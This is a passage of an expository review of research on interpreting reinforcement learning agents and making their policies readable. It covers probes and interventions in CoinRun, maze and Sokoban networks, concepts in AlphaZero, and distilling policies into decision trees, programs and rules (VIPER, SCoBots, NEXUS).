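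Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are exploratory. The maps can suggest what an agent responds to, but researchers then have to test this by experiment. The results come from one type of network on two games, so they don't show how often maps mislead. They are also compatible with the hint-pixel test, because the map in Amidar also located something that mattered to the network, though it didn't show how the network used it.

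### Probes and interventions

To look for a concept inside the network, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. They run the agent many times, record the activations g at some layer, and label each recording with the correct answer, such as whether a coin is in view. The probe gives each possible answer k a score,

score(k) = wₖ · g

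which is a weighted sum of the activations. Training sets the weights wₖ so that the correct answer tends to score highest. If the probe is accurate on new recordings, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The probes accurately predicted many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts became predictable at about the time in training when the program's opening play was developing fastest.

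An accurate probe for a concept does not show that the network uses it. The probe may be computing the concept from traces of the raw input, so careful researchers train a second probe on the input alone for comparison. Even if the network has computed the concept, later layers may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with the concept. For example, a probe trained to detect the coin in CoinRun could succeed on a network that responds only to the wall beside the coin.

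An intervention provides stronger evidence. A researcher changes the activations to represent a different value of the concept, then checks whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. This also needs a control, because any large change to the activations may affect what the agent does.

### Removing hazards from a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested their interpretation of a CoinRun network by editing its weights. The agent had no memory and saw one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time. The network passed each image through five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, and then through three fully connected layers to produce nine action scores and a value estimate. The layer sizes imply roughly 360,000 weights. After about two billion training steps, the agent failed around one level in 200.

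To find out what the value estimate depended on, they used a method called integrated gradients. It raises all the activations in a layer together, from zero to their actual levels, and adds up how much each one changes the estimate F along the way:

contribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

The activations' contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the estimate minus its baseline value. Hilton and colleagues grouped the contributions into a few features and looked at the game images that activated each feature most. The features they found in the third convolutional layer included ones for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. These features also explained some errors. For example, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for one step.

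They then edited the weights to keep a particular feature from reaching the next layer, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each network failed, by cause.

| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
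| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. This is good evidence that the network used the feature to avoid buzzsaws. But the increase in failures was only about 39 per cent of that caused by making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Hilton and colleagues could not raise this figure above about 50 per cent without harming the agent's other abilities.

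Contributions to the value estimate might also help predict what an agent will do when the coin is moved. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of a level comes into view. Hilton and colleagues point out that the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall that appears with it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The totals are the same in every ordinary level and differ only when the coin and wall are apart. Reliable contributions would distinguish the two networks before the coin is moved. In practice, some contributions had an unexpected sign or behaved strangely on unusual frames, and Hilton and colleagues advise interpreting them with care.

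### Redirecting a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top right corner. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Mini and colleagues first looked at about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, at a fork, between the cheese and the corner, and found that it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Using three measurements of distance, they could predict its choice 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the choice even when they controlled for the number of steps the agent would have to take.

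About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at the channels for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 that tracked its position. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese.

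The researchers could redirect the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, multiplied the probabilities of the n steps on the direct path to the chosen square, and took the nth root so that long and short paths would be comparable. The average over all squares in 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step figures, so at 0.695 the agent would have less than a 3 per cent chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move.

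Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the cheese must also affect the agent's moves through parts of the network that the team had not found. The edits worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues did not identify the part of the network that draws the agent towards this corner, although that part caused the misgeneralisation.

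### Reading and overwriting a plan

In CoinRun and the maze, researchers looked for things visible on the screen. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for a plan, which the screen doesn't show. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

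The network has three layers, each with a memory of 32 channels, and each channel is an 8 × 8 grid like the board. The layers run three times per move, and each run is called a tick. The network learned from reward alone over 250 million steps, with no built-in model of the rules or search procedure.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of predictions about individual squares. They probed for two concepts:

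- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never"

Since "never" is the right answer for many squares, a probe could be accurate by always giving it. The probes were therefore scored by macro F1, which gives all five answers equal weight. If 90 per cent of squares were "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be 90 per cent accurate but have a macro F1 of only about 0.19.

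Probes trained on the activations far outperformed probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the prediction. A probe that used only the 32 activations at one square did nearly as well as one that also used the activations at the eight squares around it. The network therefore seems to store its prediction for each square at the matching position in its grid of activations.

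When the team drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. In 1,000 episodes, the team held the agent still for the first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. With more ticks, the probes predicted more accurately what the agent would later do, as one would expect if the plan was improving.

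To overwrite a plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for the answer they wanted to the activations at a square. This raises the score for that answer, because

wₖ · (g + wₖ) = wₖ · g + wₖ · wₖ

and the last term is always positive. They made 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Normally, it took the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

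| Route changed | Layer | Success with probe weights | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors, used as a control, also often worked, which makes the success rates for the probe weights less impressive. Results varied greatly between random vectors, but the probe weights did better in every case. After an intervention, the probes also detected a new plan along the long route, which suggests that the agent did not take that route by chance. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra ticks only once the probes could reliably detect its plans.

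The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly examples of routes changing in a sensible way. The probes also don't show how the network extends or abandons a route.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answered much of this for another network with the same design. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many held parts of the plan directly, so they could read it without a probe. For example, a "push right" channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They classed 59 channels as path channels of this kind, for boxes, for the agent or for several directions at once. Another 16 hold the next move or the positions of objects. They found no pattern in the remaining 21.

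The network's filters build a route from these channels. Some filters first activate path channels next to the boxes and targets. At each tick, others extend the activation by a square or so in the channel's direction, or backwards from a target. If a box is a few squares to the left of its target with nothing in between, the "push right" channel becomes active near both, and the two segments of activation grow towards each other until they meet. Weaker filters carry activation from one direction's channel into another's, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

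Obstacles produce negative activations, which the same filters spread back along the route. This erases the route and leaves room for an alternative. If a box still has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress one another at the box's square until only the strongest stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the channels for down and right, two competing routes stayed active.

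They also tested their labels by clearing what the path channels had stored from the previous step. This reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they cleared the other 37 channels. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference wasn't just due to there being more path channels.

In another test, they tried to make the agent take a different action by changing its activations. Editing the channels for box movements worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent using the corresponding probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They conclude that probes find a predictive representation, not a causal one, because probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. This conclusion seems fair for the agent's movements but too strong for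 the boxes, where the probe did nearly as well as the channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network does not give long routes weaker activations, even though Sokoban's reward favours short routes by taking away 0.1 for every step. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to its target in fewer ticks. Neither the reward nor the agent's behaviour would have revealed this. The team used the finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also made the route-extending filters 1.4 times as strong, and the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a level on a 40 × 40 board.

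They describe the network as only partly reverse-engineered. The 21 remaining channels have no label, and clearing channels outside the plan causes a loss of performance that they call smaller but not negligible. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

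A probe can only find concepts that a person has thought to label, but AlphaZero plays chess better than any human and may have learned things that people don't know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for these. They represented a concept as a direction v in the activations of a layer and searched for the v with the smallest total

|v₁| + |v₂| + …

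that met a set of constraints, taken either from single positions or from sequences of moves. Minimising this total sets many of the entries to zero, which helps to exclude irrelevant information. Like KataGo, AlphaZero combines its network with a search, so Schut and colleagues drew on both.

They then kept only the concepts that were new and teachable. To count as new, a concept had to contain information present in the activations from AlphaZero's games but absent from those for human games. To test whether a concept was teachable, they checked whether another program with no prior knowledge of it could learn it and use it in a task.

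Finally, the researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including former world champions. The players first tried puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one example, most players would capture with a rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

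The grandmasters' improvement suggests that the concepts extracted from AlphaZero contained something useful to experts. But the study compared only four people with their own earlier performance, so practice with this type of puzzle could explain some of the improvement. The grandmasters also learned the concepts from examples, without having them explained in words, so a player who finds AlphaZero's move may choose it for a different reason than the one represented in the network.

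### The work involved

Each of these results took a lot of expert labour. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel in their network, Mini and colleagues looked through 128 channels at one point in theirs, and Hilton and colleagues labelled their features by hand. The networks were also small. Researchers have traced mechanisms in much larger language models, but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the algorithms explained there are simpler than the one in their Sokoban network.

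The maze and Sokoban networks were easier to interpret because their activations form grids that match the game board, so a person can see which channels track the cheese or mark a route. The activations of a network that controls an insulin pump from a list of measurements have no such layout. Hilton and colleagues also made their network easier to read by reducing the convolutional layers from 12 in the original design to five, which concentrated the features for objects in one layer. Even so, a standard technique for image classifiers, which generates the picture that most activates a given unit, produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer.

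Training conditions may also affect how readable a network is. Hilton and colleagues trained CoinRun networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each network's features they could interpret. The average share was 20 per cent for networks trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent for those trained on 100,000. Success on new levels also rose with the number of training levels, from about 63 to 99 per cent. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training produces readable features because it forces a network to learn things that apply generally. They call this highly unproven, since the judgements were subjective and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on.

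Some of the labelling can be automated. After studying one Sokoban network by hand, Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels of four more with a program that measured how well each channel predicted later moves. They found the same kinds of channels and filters. But the program looked for categories that people had identified in the first network. For a different game, someone would first have to guess what a plan might consist of, as Bush and colleagues did when they chose their two concepts.

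## Policies written as trees, rules or programs, compared with neural networks

Even the small Sokoban network took a lot of work to interpret by hand. Designers can avoid this work by giving the policy a readable form from the start, such as a small decision tree or a short program. However, the policy may earn a lower return, and a tree or program can still be too large for anyone to follow.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

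Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90 per cent of decisions, a reader can't tell whether a given decision is among the other 10 per cent. Even an explanation that always gives the same answers as the model may use different inputs to reach them.

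Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so the simple model may have used race as a stand-in for things that COMPAS measures directly. Since the formula is secret, outsiders can't settle the question by reading it.

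Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, though many researchers assume it. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of inputs, about 70 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by reading its models and correcting the data.

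Rudin and colleagues offer a reason to expect such results. When a great many models predict almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. A rough way to check whether there are many such models is to run several different algorithms and see whether they score alike.

These examples all come from supervised learning, mostly with inputs that are meaningful on their own. In reinforcement learning, a small error changes the next state, which may lead to another error. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no general method for making deep reinforcement learning policies that both performed well and showed their reasoning. Rules also need inputs such as "block 1 is on block 2". An agent that sees only pixels needs another program to extract these facts, and that program is often a neural network.

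### Copying a network into a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that distils a trained network into a decision tree by training the tree to imitate the network.

The simplest approach is to record the teacher's play and fit a tree to it, but the student then learns only about states that the teacher reaches. After one mistake, it may enter a state that the teacher never reaches and have no example to follow. An earlier algorithm, DAgger, solves this by letting the student play and recording what the teacher would have done in each state. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on simple control tasks and simulated robots in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, and found that DAgger produced better students.

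VIPER adds weights to DAgger, so that the student concentrates on the states where mistakes are expensive:

1. The teacher plays several episodes, and the algorithm records the states.
2. The algorithm labels each state with the teacher's action and adds it to the dataset.
3. It draws a new sample from the dataset, favouring states with high weights, and fits a tree to the sample.
4. The new tree plays several episodes, and the algorithm returns to step 2 with the states it visited.
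5. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the tree that did best in validation.

The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V and Q are the teacher's values and the minimum is over all actions. It measures how much return the worst action would lose. Take two states with two actions each:

Q = 10 and 9.9: w = 10 − 9.9 = 0.1

Q = 10 and 0: w = 10 − 0 = 10

The choice of action hardly matters in the first state, but in the second the wrong action loses everything. Suppose the dataset holds 1,000 states of the first kind and 10 of the second. Without weights, the second kind makes up about 1 per cent of the data, and a small tree may use all its branches on the first. The weights add up to 100 for each kind, so about half of the weighted sample comes from the ten states of the second kind.

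Bastani and colleagues prove by example that agreement with the teacher can be a poor measure of a student's performance. One student disagrees with the teacher only a few times, however long the episode lasts, and earns nothing, while another disagrees on a fixed share of steps and earns almost the full return. They also prove that, with VIPER's kind of weighting, the student's loss grows in proportion to the length of the episode if the student is accurate in the critical states. The earlier guarantee for DAgger allowed the loss to grow with the square of the length.

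VIPER weights each state by the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest action values, which can exaggerate how much the student's likely mistakes matter. If a state has three actions with values of 10, 9.9 and 0, its weight is 10, even if the student would only ever confuse the first two. When a teacher outputs probabilities instead of values, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q. A state where the teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 then gets a weight of about 4.6. This weight reflects how sure the teacher is, and the teacher may be very sure about a choice that makes little difference.

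VIPER's trees matched their teachers with perfect scores on Cart-Pole, a toy version of Pong, and Atari Pong played from a list of object positions. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth of the size of DAgger's. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that smaller or better trees were still possible. One likely reason is that VIPER fits its trees with CART, a standard algorithm that chooses one test at a time and never revises earlier choices. In a supervised learning example from Rudin and colleagues, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69 per cent accuracy on new data, while an algorithm that optimises the whole tree produced one with nine leaves and 73 per cent accuracy. Some of the performance that trees appear to lose may therefore come from the fitting method.

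### Proving that a tree never loses

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. In their simplified version of Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the agent loses if the ball gets past its paddle. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The tree and the ball's motion both follow simple linear rules within each region of the state space.

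The proof starts with the ball in the upper half of the screen. If the ball always returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from its new position, so the agent never loses. A solver searched for a starting state from which the ball doesn't return in time and found one, exposing a fault in a tree that had earned a perfect score in play. After the paddle was lengthened slightly, the solver found no such state. Because the search covers every allowed starting state, its result is much stronger than that of a thousand successful test games.

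The proof needs exact rules for how the game moves. The researchers had no such rules for Atari Pong, so they could check only whether small changes to the inputs would change the tree's action. For Cart-Pole, they checked whether the pole stays up, but only over the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of its motion. None of this requires a person to understand the tree.

### Programs, directly trained trees and concept bottlenecks

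A program can express some policies more briefly than a tree, because it can do arithmetic and refer to past measurements. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. They used a small language designed for the purpose. As *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) explains, one of its functions reads a sensor, so a program can ask for the latest engine speed. An invented rule of this kind might be:

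if the car is near the middle of the track, throttle = 4 × (0.5 − engine speed); otherwise, throttle = 2 × (0.5 − engine speed)

The method first trains a neural network to drive, then searches for a program that behaves as much like the network as possible. A person also has to supply a sketch, an outline of the program with parts left blank. Without a sketch, there were too many possible programs for the search to reliably find one that completed a lap. Some of the structure that makes the final program readable therefore came from the person who wrote the sketch. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes the programs' performance as lower than that of deep reinforcement learning but still satisfactory. Rudin and colleagues add that the programs worked in environments they had not encountered.

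Another option is to train a tree by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. Training normally calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the return. In a tree, moving a threshold slightly usually changes none of the recorded decisions, so this calculation doesn't show which way to move it. One remedy is to train with soft tests, which send each state partly down both branches, and replace them with yes-or-no tests at the end. The final tree may then act differently from the one that was trained. SYMPOL, a method that Marton and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this mismatch by optimising the tree directly.

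In a concept bottleneck, all the information used to make a decision must pass through a set of named quantities, such as the ball's height or the distance between two objects. Delfosse and colleagues used this design in 2024 for agents they call SCoBots. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoBots' policies as sets of rules fitted to match a neural network.

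Named concepts help reveal shortcuts such as the Pong agent's reliance on its opponent's paddle. The built-in opponent tries to keep its paddle level with the ball, so in ordinary games an agent that follows the paddle looks the same as one that follows the ball. In a policy written as rules, this reliance appears as a condition on the opponent's position. A designer who sees it can remove that position from the list of concepts and retrain the agent. Kohler and colleagues cite SCoBots as a case where interpretability helped detect misaligned behaviour.

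The reader still has to recognise the condition as a fault. A rule that refers to the opponent in Pong isn't necessarily a shortcut, because an agent has good reasons to look at its opponent, such as deciding where to aim.

### A network with a meaning for every neuron

Tjoa and Guan (2021), in *Self Reward Design with Fine-grained Interpretability*, keep the neural network but set its weights by hand, so that each neuron has a meaning before any training takes place. Their simplest agent is a robot fish that can see three squares and has to eat before its energy runs out. Food has a value of 0.5 and an empty square has a value of 0. The "food here" neuron subtracts 0.5 from the value of the fish's own square and passes the result, x, through

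activation = ε / (x² + ε)

where ε is a small number. If there is food, x is 0 and the activation is 1. If there is none, x is −0.5, and with ε = 0.01 the activation is about 0.04. A second neuron does the same for food further ahead, and the designer connects both to the actions "eat" and "move".

Another group of hand-set neurons then classifies the action as correct or incorrect. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase its confidence in whichever classification is already more likely. The untrained fish survived, but at half energy it would swim past food. After 12,000 rounds of training, it ate whenever it could and kept more energy on average.

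Tjoa and Guan present this as a way to avoid specifying a reward. But the designer still has to decide which actions are correct and build that decision into the judging neurons. A mistake there could lead training toward the wrong behavior, just as a badly designed reward would.

They also tested the method in lavaland, the kind of grid used to test inverse reward design. One set of neurons responds to grass, another to dirt and another to the target. If no set responds to a square, the robot treats the square as unknown and avoids it. The designer writes this caution directly into the network, whereas inverse reward design derives it from uncertainty about what the designer wanted. The network has only 180 trainable weights. The table shows how often the robot reached the target within 36 steps on 4,096 maps, with four runs for each setting.

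| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No lava | 76–77% | 86%, 85%, 82%, 87% |
| No lava, higher score for the target | 86–87% | 94%, 59%, 93%, 42% |
| Lava, unknown squares avoided | 82–83% | 89%, 89%, 84%, 76% |
| Lava, unknown squares not avoided | 84–85% | 88%, 91%, 87%, 91% |

With avoidance switched on, the robot hardly ever crossed lava. Training usually helped, but three of the 16 trained networks did worse than their untrained versions. At least one of the three had weights that looked normal, so inspecting the weights could miss a failure even when every part of the network had a known purpose.

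The method depends heavily on what the designer already knows. Before building a network for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner in the MuJoCo physics simulator, Tjoa and Guan found by trial and error that it could run by repeatedly swinging its front thigh for 25 time steps and then its back thigh for 25. They then designed neurons that recognise a stable standing pose and trigger these swings. The half-cheetah ran without training, and the benefit of further training was unclear. Tjoa and Guan did not compare it with a deep reinforcement learning agent or report how long the design took. They also expect the method to be difficult to apply to problems with many inputs, such as images.

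### What readability costs, task by task

Kohler and colleagues made a much broader comparison by distilling networks into about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees (which test weighted sums of inputs instead of single inputs) and small neural networks. For Atari games, the inputs were lists of objects rather than pixels.

How easily someone can read a policy depends partly on how it is written down. One of the linear policies plays Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In ordinary code, a single call to a software library hides all its calculations. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python. This one calculates three scores from the car's position, x, and its velocity, v:

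push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

and takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and it pushes left. In both cases, the policy pushes the car the way it is already going, which builds up speed. A person can work this out with a pencil, but has to try a few states to see the pattern.

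Researchers call a policy simulatable if a person could carry out its calculations. Kohler and colleagues estimated this by measuring how long a computer takes to choose one action with the unfolded policy and how many bytes the policy takes up. The time is meant to reflect the effort of following one decision, and the size the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can rank policies differently because a single decision uses only one path through a tree. Trees were easier to simulate than neural networks when measured by time, but a network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

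Kohler and colleagues consider their two measures a success because the results agree with earlier work. User studies had found trees easier to understand, and other researchers had argued that a compact network can be easier to take in as a whole than a deep tree. But if one measure favours trees and the other can favour networks, at least one of them will agree with almost any earlier finding. Most of the user studies they cite also looked at ordinary classifiers, which make one decision at a time.

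On the simple control tasks, distilled policies almost always matched their teachers. On the robot tasks and Atari games, they fell short on average. No form of policy was best everywhere:

- In Lunar Lander, which has eight inputs, a small neural network gave the best balance between return and readability. Up to a point, simpler policies did no worse.
- In Pong, which has 20 inputs, a tree was best, and policies had to be fairly simple to succeed at all.
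- In HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs, some relatively readable policies passed the threshold for success.
- In Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs, no distilled policy passed.

The number of inputs best predicted how readable the good policies were. This is consistent with short programs being harder to find when there are many quantities to combine. But the three tasks with the most inputs were all Atari games, so something else about those games may also have affected readability.

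The results also depend on the thresholds for counting a task as solved. Kohler and colleagues lowered some thresholds that they considered too strict, and counted HalfCheetah as solved at a return of 3,000. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) tested a neural network that averaged 8,898 on the same kind of robot, and distilled it and nine other networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves.

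| Task | Network's average return | Tree's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| Mountain Car | −101 | −102 |
| Mountain Car, continuous controls | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous controls | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree lost more than half of the return on Walker2d and 44 per cent on HalfCheetah, both robots with several joints. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the trees were too small for these tasks, so a better score might have required a larger tree, even harder to read. In Lunar Lander, the tree did much better than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better, but they did not test this.

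### Cutting a tree down to size

Since a tree with 1,024 leaves is too large for most readers to follow, Ringer and Tokic then pruned their trees. Their most successful method counts how often the agent visits each part of the tree, removes the least visited parts, and runs the smaller tree to check its performance. If removing a group of nodes lowers the return too much, the method splits the group in half and tries removing each half separately. It also merges any two leaves from the same test that give the same action, which doesn't change the policy.

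To be accepted, a smaller tree needs a return of at least

min(max(R − Δ, Φ), Γ)

where R is the return of the previous tree, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor and Γ is the original return minus Δ. If the original return is 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160, then Γ is 190. After a tree that scores 185, the next must score at least 175. Small losses can therefore add up over several steps, but the return can't fall below 160.

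Pruning reduced the Cart-Pole tree to six leaves without hurting its performance. On Lunar Lander with continuous controls, average returns were 236 with 1,024 leaves, 164 with 126 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves. Returns varied by roughly 90 to 150 points around these averages, so the 32-leaf tree's advantage over the 126-leaf tree could be due to chance.

Pruning rarely visited branches from a tree may also remove its rules for emergencies, which an engineer would most want to keep. The pruned tree could look simpler and score just as well, because the loss affects the return only if an emergency occurs during the test episodes.

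### Readable rules that choose between neural skills

Another way to keep the readable part short is to have it make only the high-level decisions. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, present a system called NEXUS, in which a set of rules chooses a skill at every step and a neural network carries it out. In Seaquest, the player has to rescue divers, fight enemies and surface for oxygen. One version of the rules is:

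- If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
- Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
- Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
- Otherwise, fight.

A language model can write these rules, and a separate reward for each skill, from the game's manual and a description of the objects on the screen. The generated functions generally made sense, but Emunds and colleagues warn that such code can contain errors and needs human review. People also have to adapt it to the rest of the system and, where necessary, correct thresholds, the order of the rules or terms in the rewards.

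In a second version, several conditions can hold at once, and a network chooses among the skills they allow. This avoids writing a rule for every conflict, such as when a diver and an enemy are both nearby, but the reader can no longer tell from the rules alone which skill the agent will choose. In a third version, a network chooses freely among the skills.

Emunds and colleagues tested NEXUS on Seaquest, Kangaroo and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and trained each agent six times. NEXUS agents scored about as well as standard deep reinforcement learning agents, or better, and they made more progress towards the goals in the games' manuals. In Seaquest, the standard agents mostly shot enemies for points, while NEXUS agents also rescued divers.

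That comparison gives NEXUS an advantage, because its skills were trained with rewards tailored to those goals. Comparing versions of NEXUS shows more about the effect of the rules. The version without rules used the same skill rewards and also scored well, so readable rules were probably not the main reason for the high scores. But it adapted less well when the researchers removed the enemies from the Atari games. In Seaquest, an agent with explicit rules skips the condition about nearby enemies and looks for a diver. The agents with rules improved in Seaquest without enemies, though the agent that relied on rules alone did somewhat worse in the simplified Kangaroo. In Crafter, all three versions still performed well when the researchers removed the need to drink.

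Emunds and colleagues also compared the length of their rules with that of NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose the agent's basic actions:

| Policy for Seaquest | Rules | Conditions in total | Average conditions checked per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules and network | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |

Much of this reduction comes from not counting parts of the policy. NUDGE's rules cover the agent's movements, whereas NEXUS uses neural networks for those. If the submarine crashes into a shark while trying to rescue a diver, NEXUS's rules show why it went towards the diver but not why it failed to steer around the shark. The short rules also leave out detail, since a condition such as "an enemy is close" is computed by separate code with its own threshold.

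### When a tree or program is too long to read

A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves reaches a decision in ten yes-or-no tests, so a reader could explain any single action, but understanding the whole policy would require taking in 1,024 cases. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that with VIPER, one can always extract the rule behind an action, but a person can't do the calculations of a very deep tree.

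Rudin mentions the common estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The four rules for Seaquest are within that limit, but most trees in these experiments probably are not. Ringer and Tokic note that a larger tree may still be easier to read than a smaller one if its tests refer to things that people understand. Tjoa and Guan point out a weakness of programs in the work of Verma and colleagues, which is that an automatic search can combine readable parts into a convoluted whole. Seven nested formulas with fitted constants may therefore be unmanageable, even though seven conditions on the pole's angle are not.

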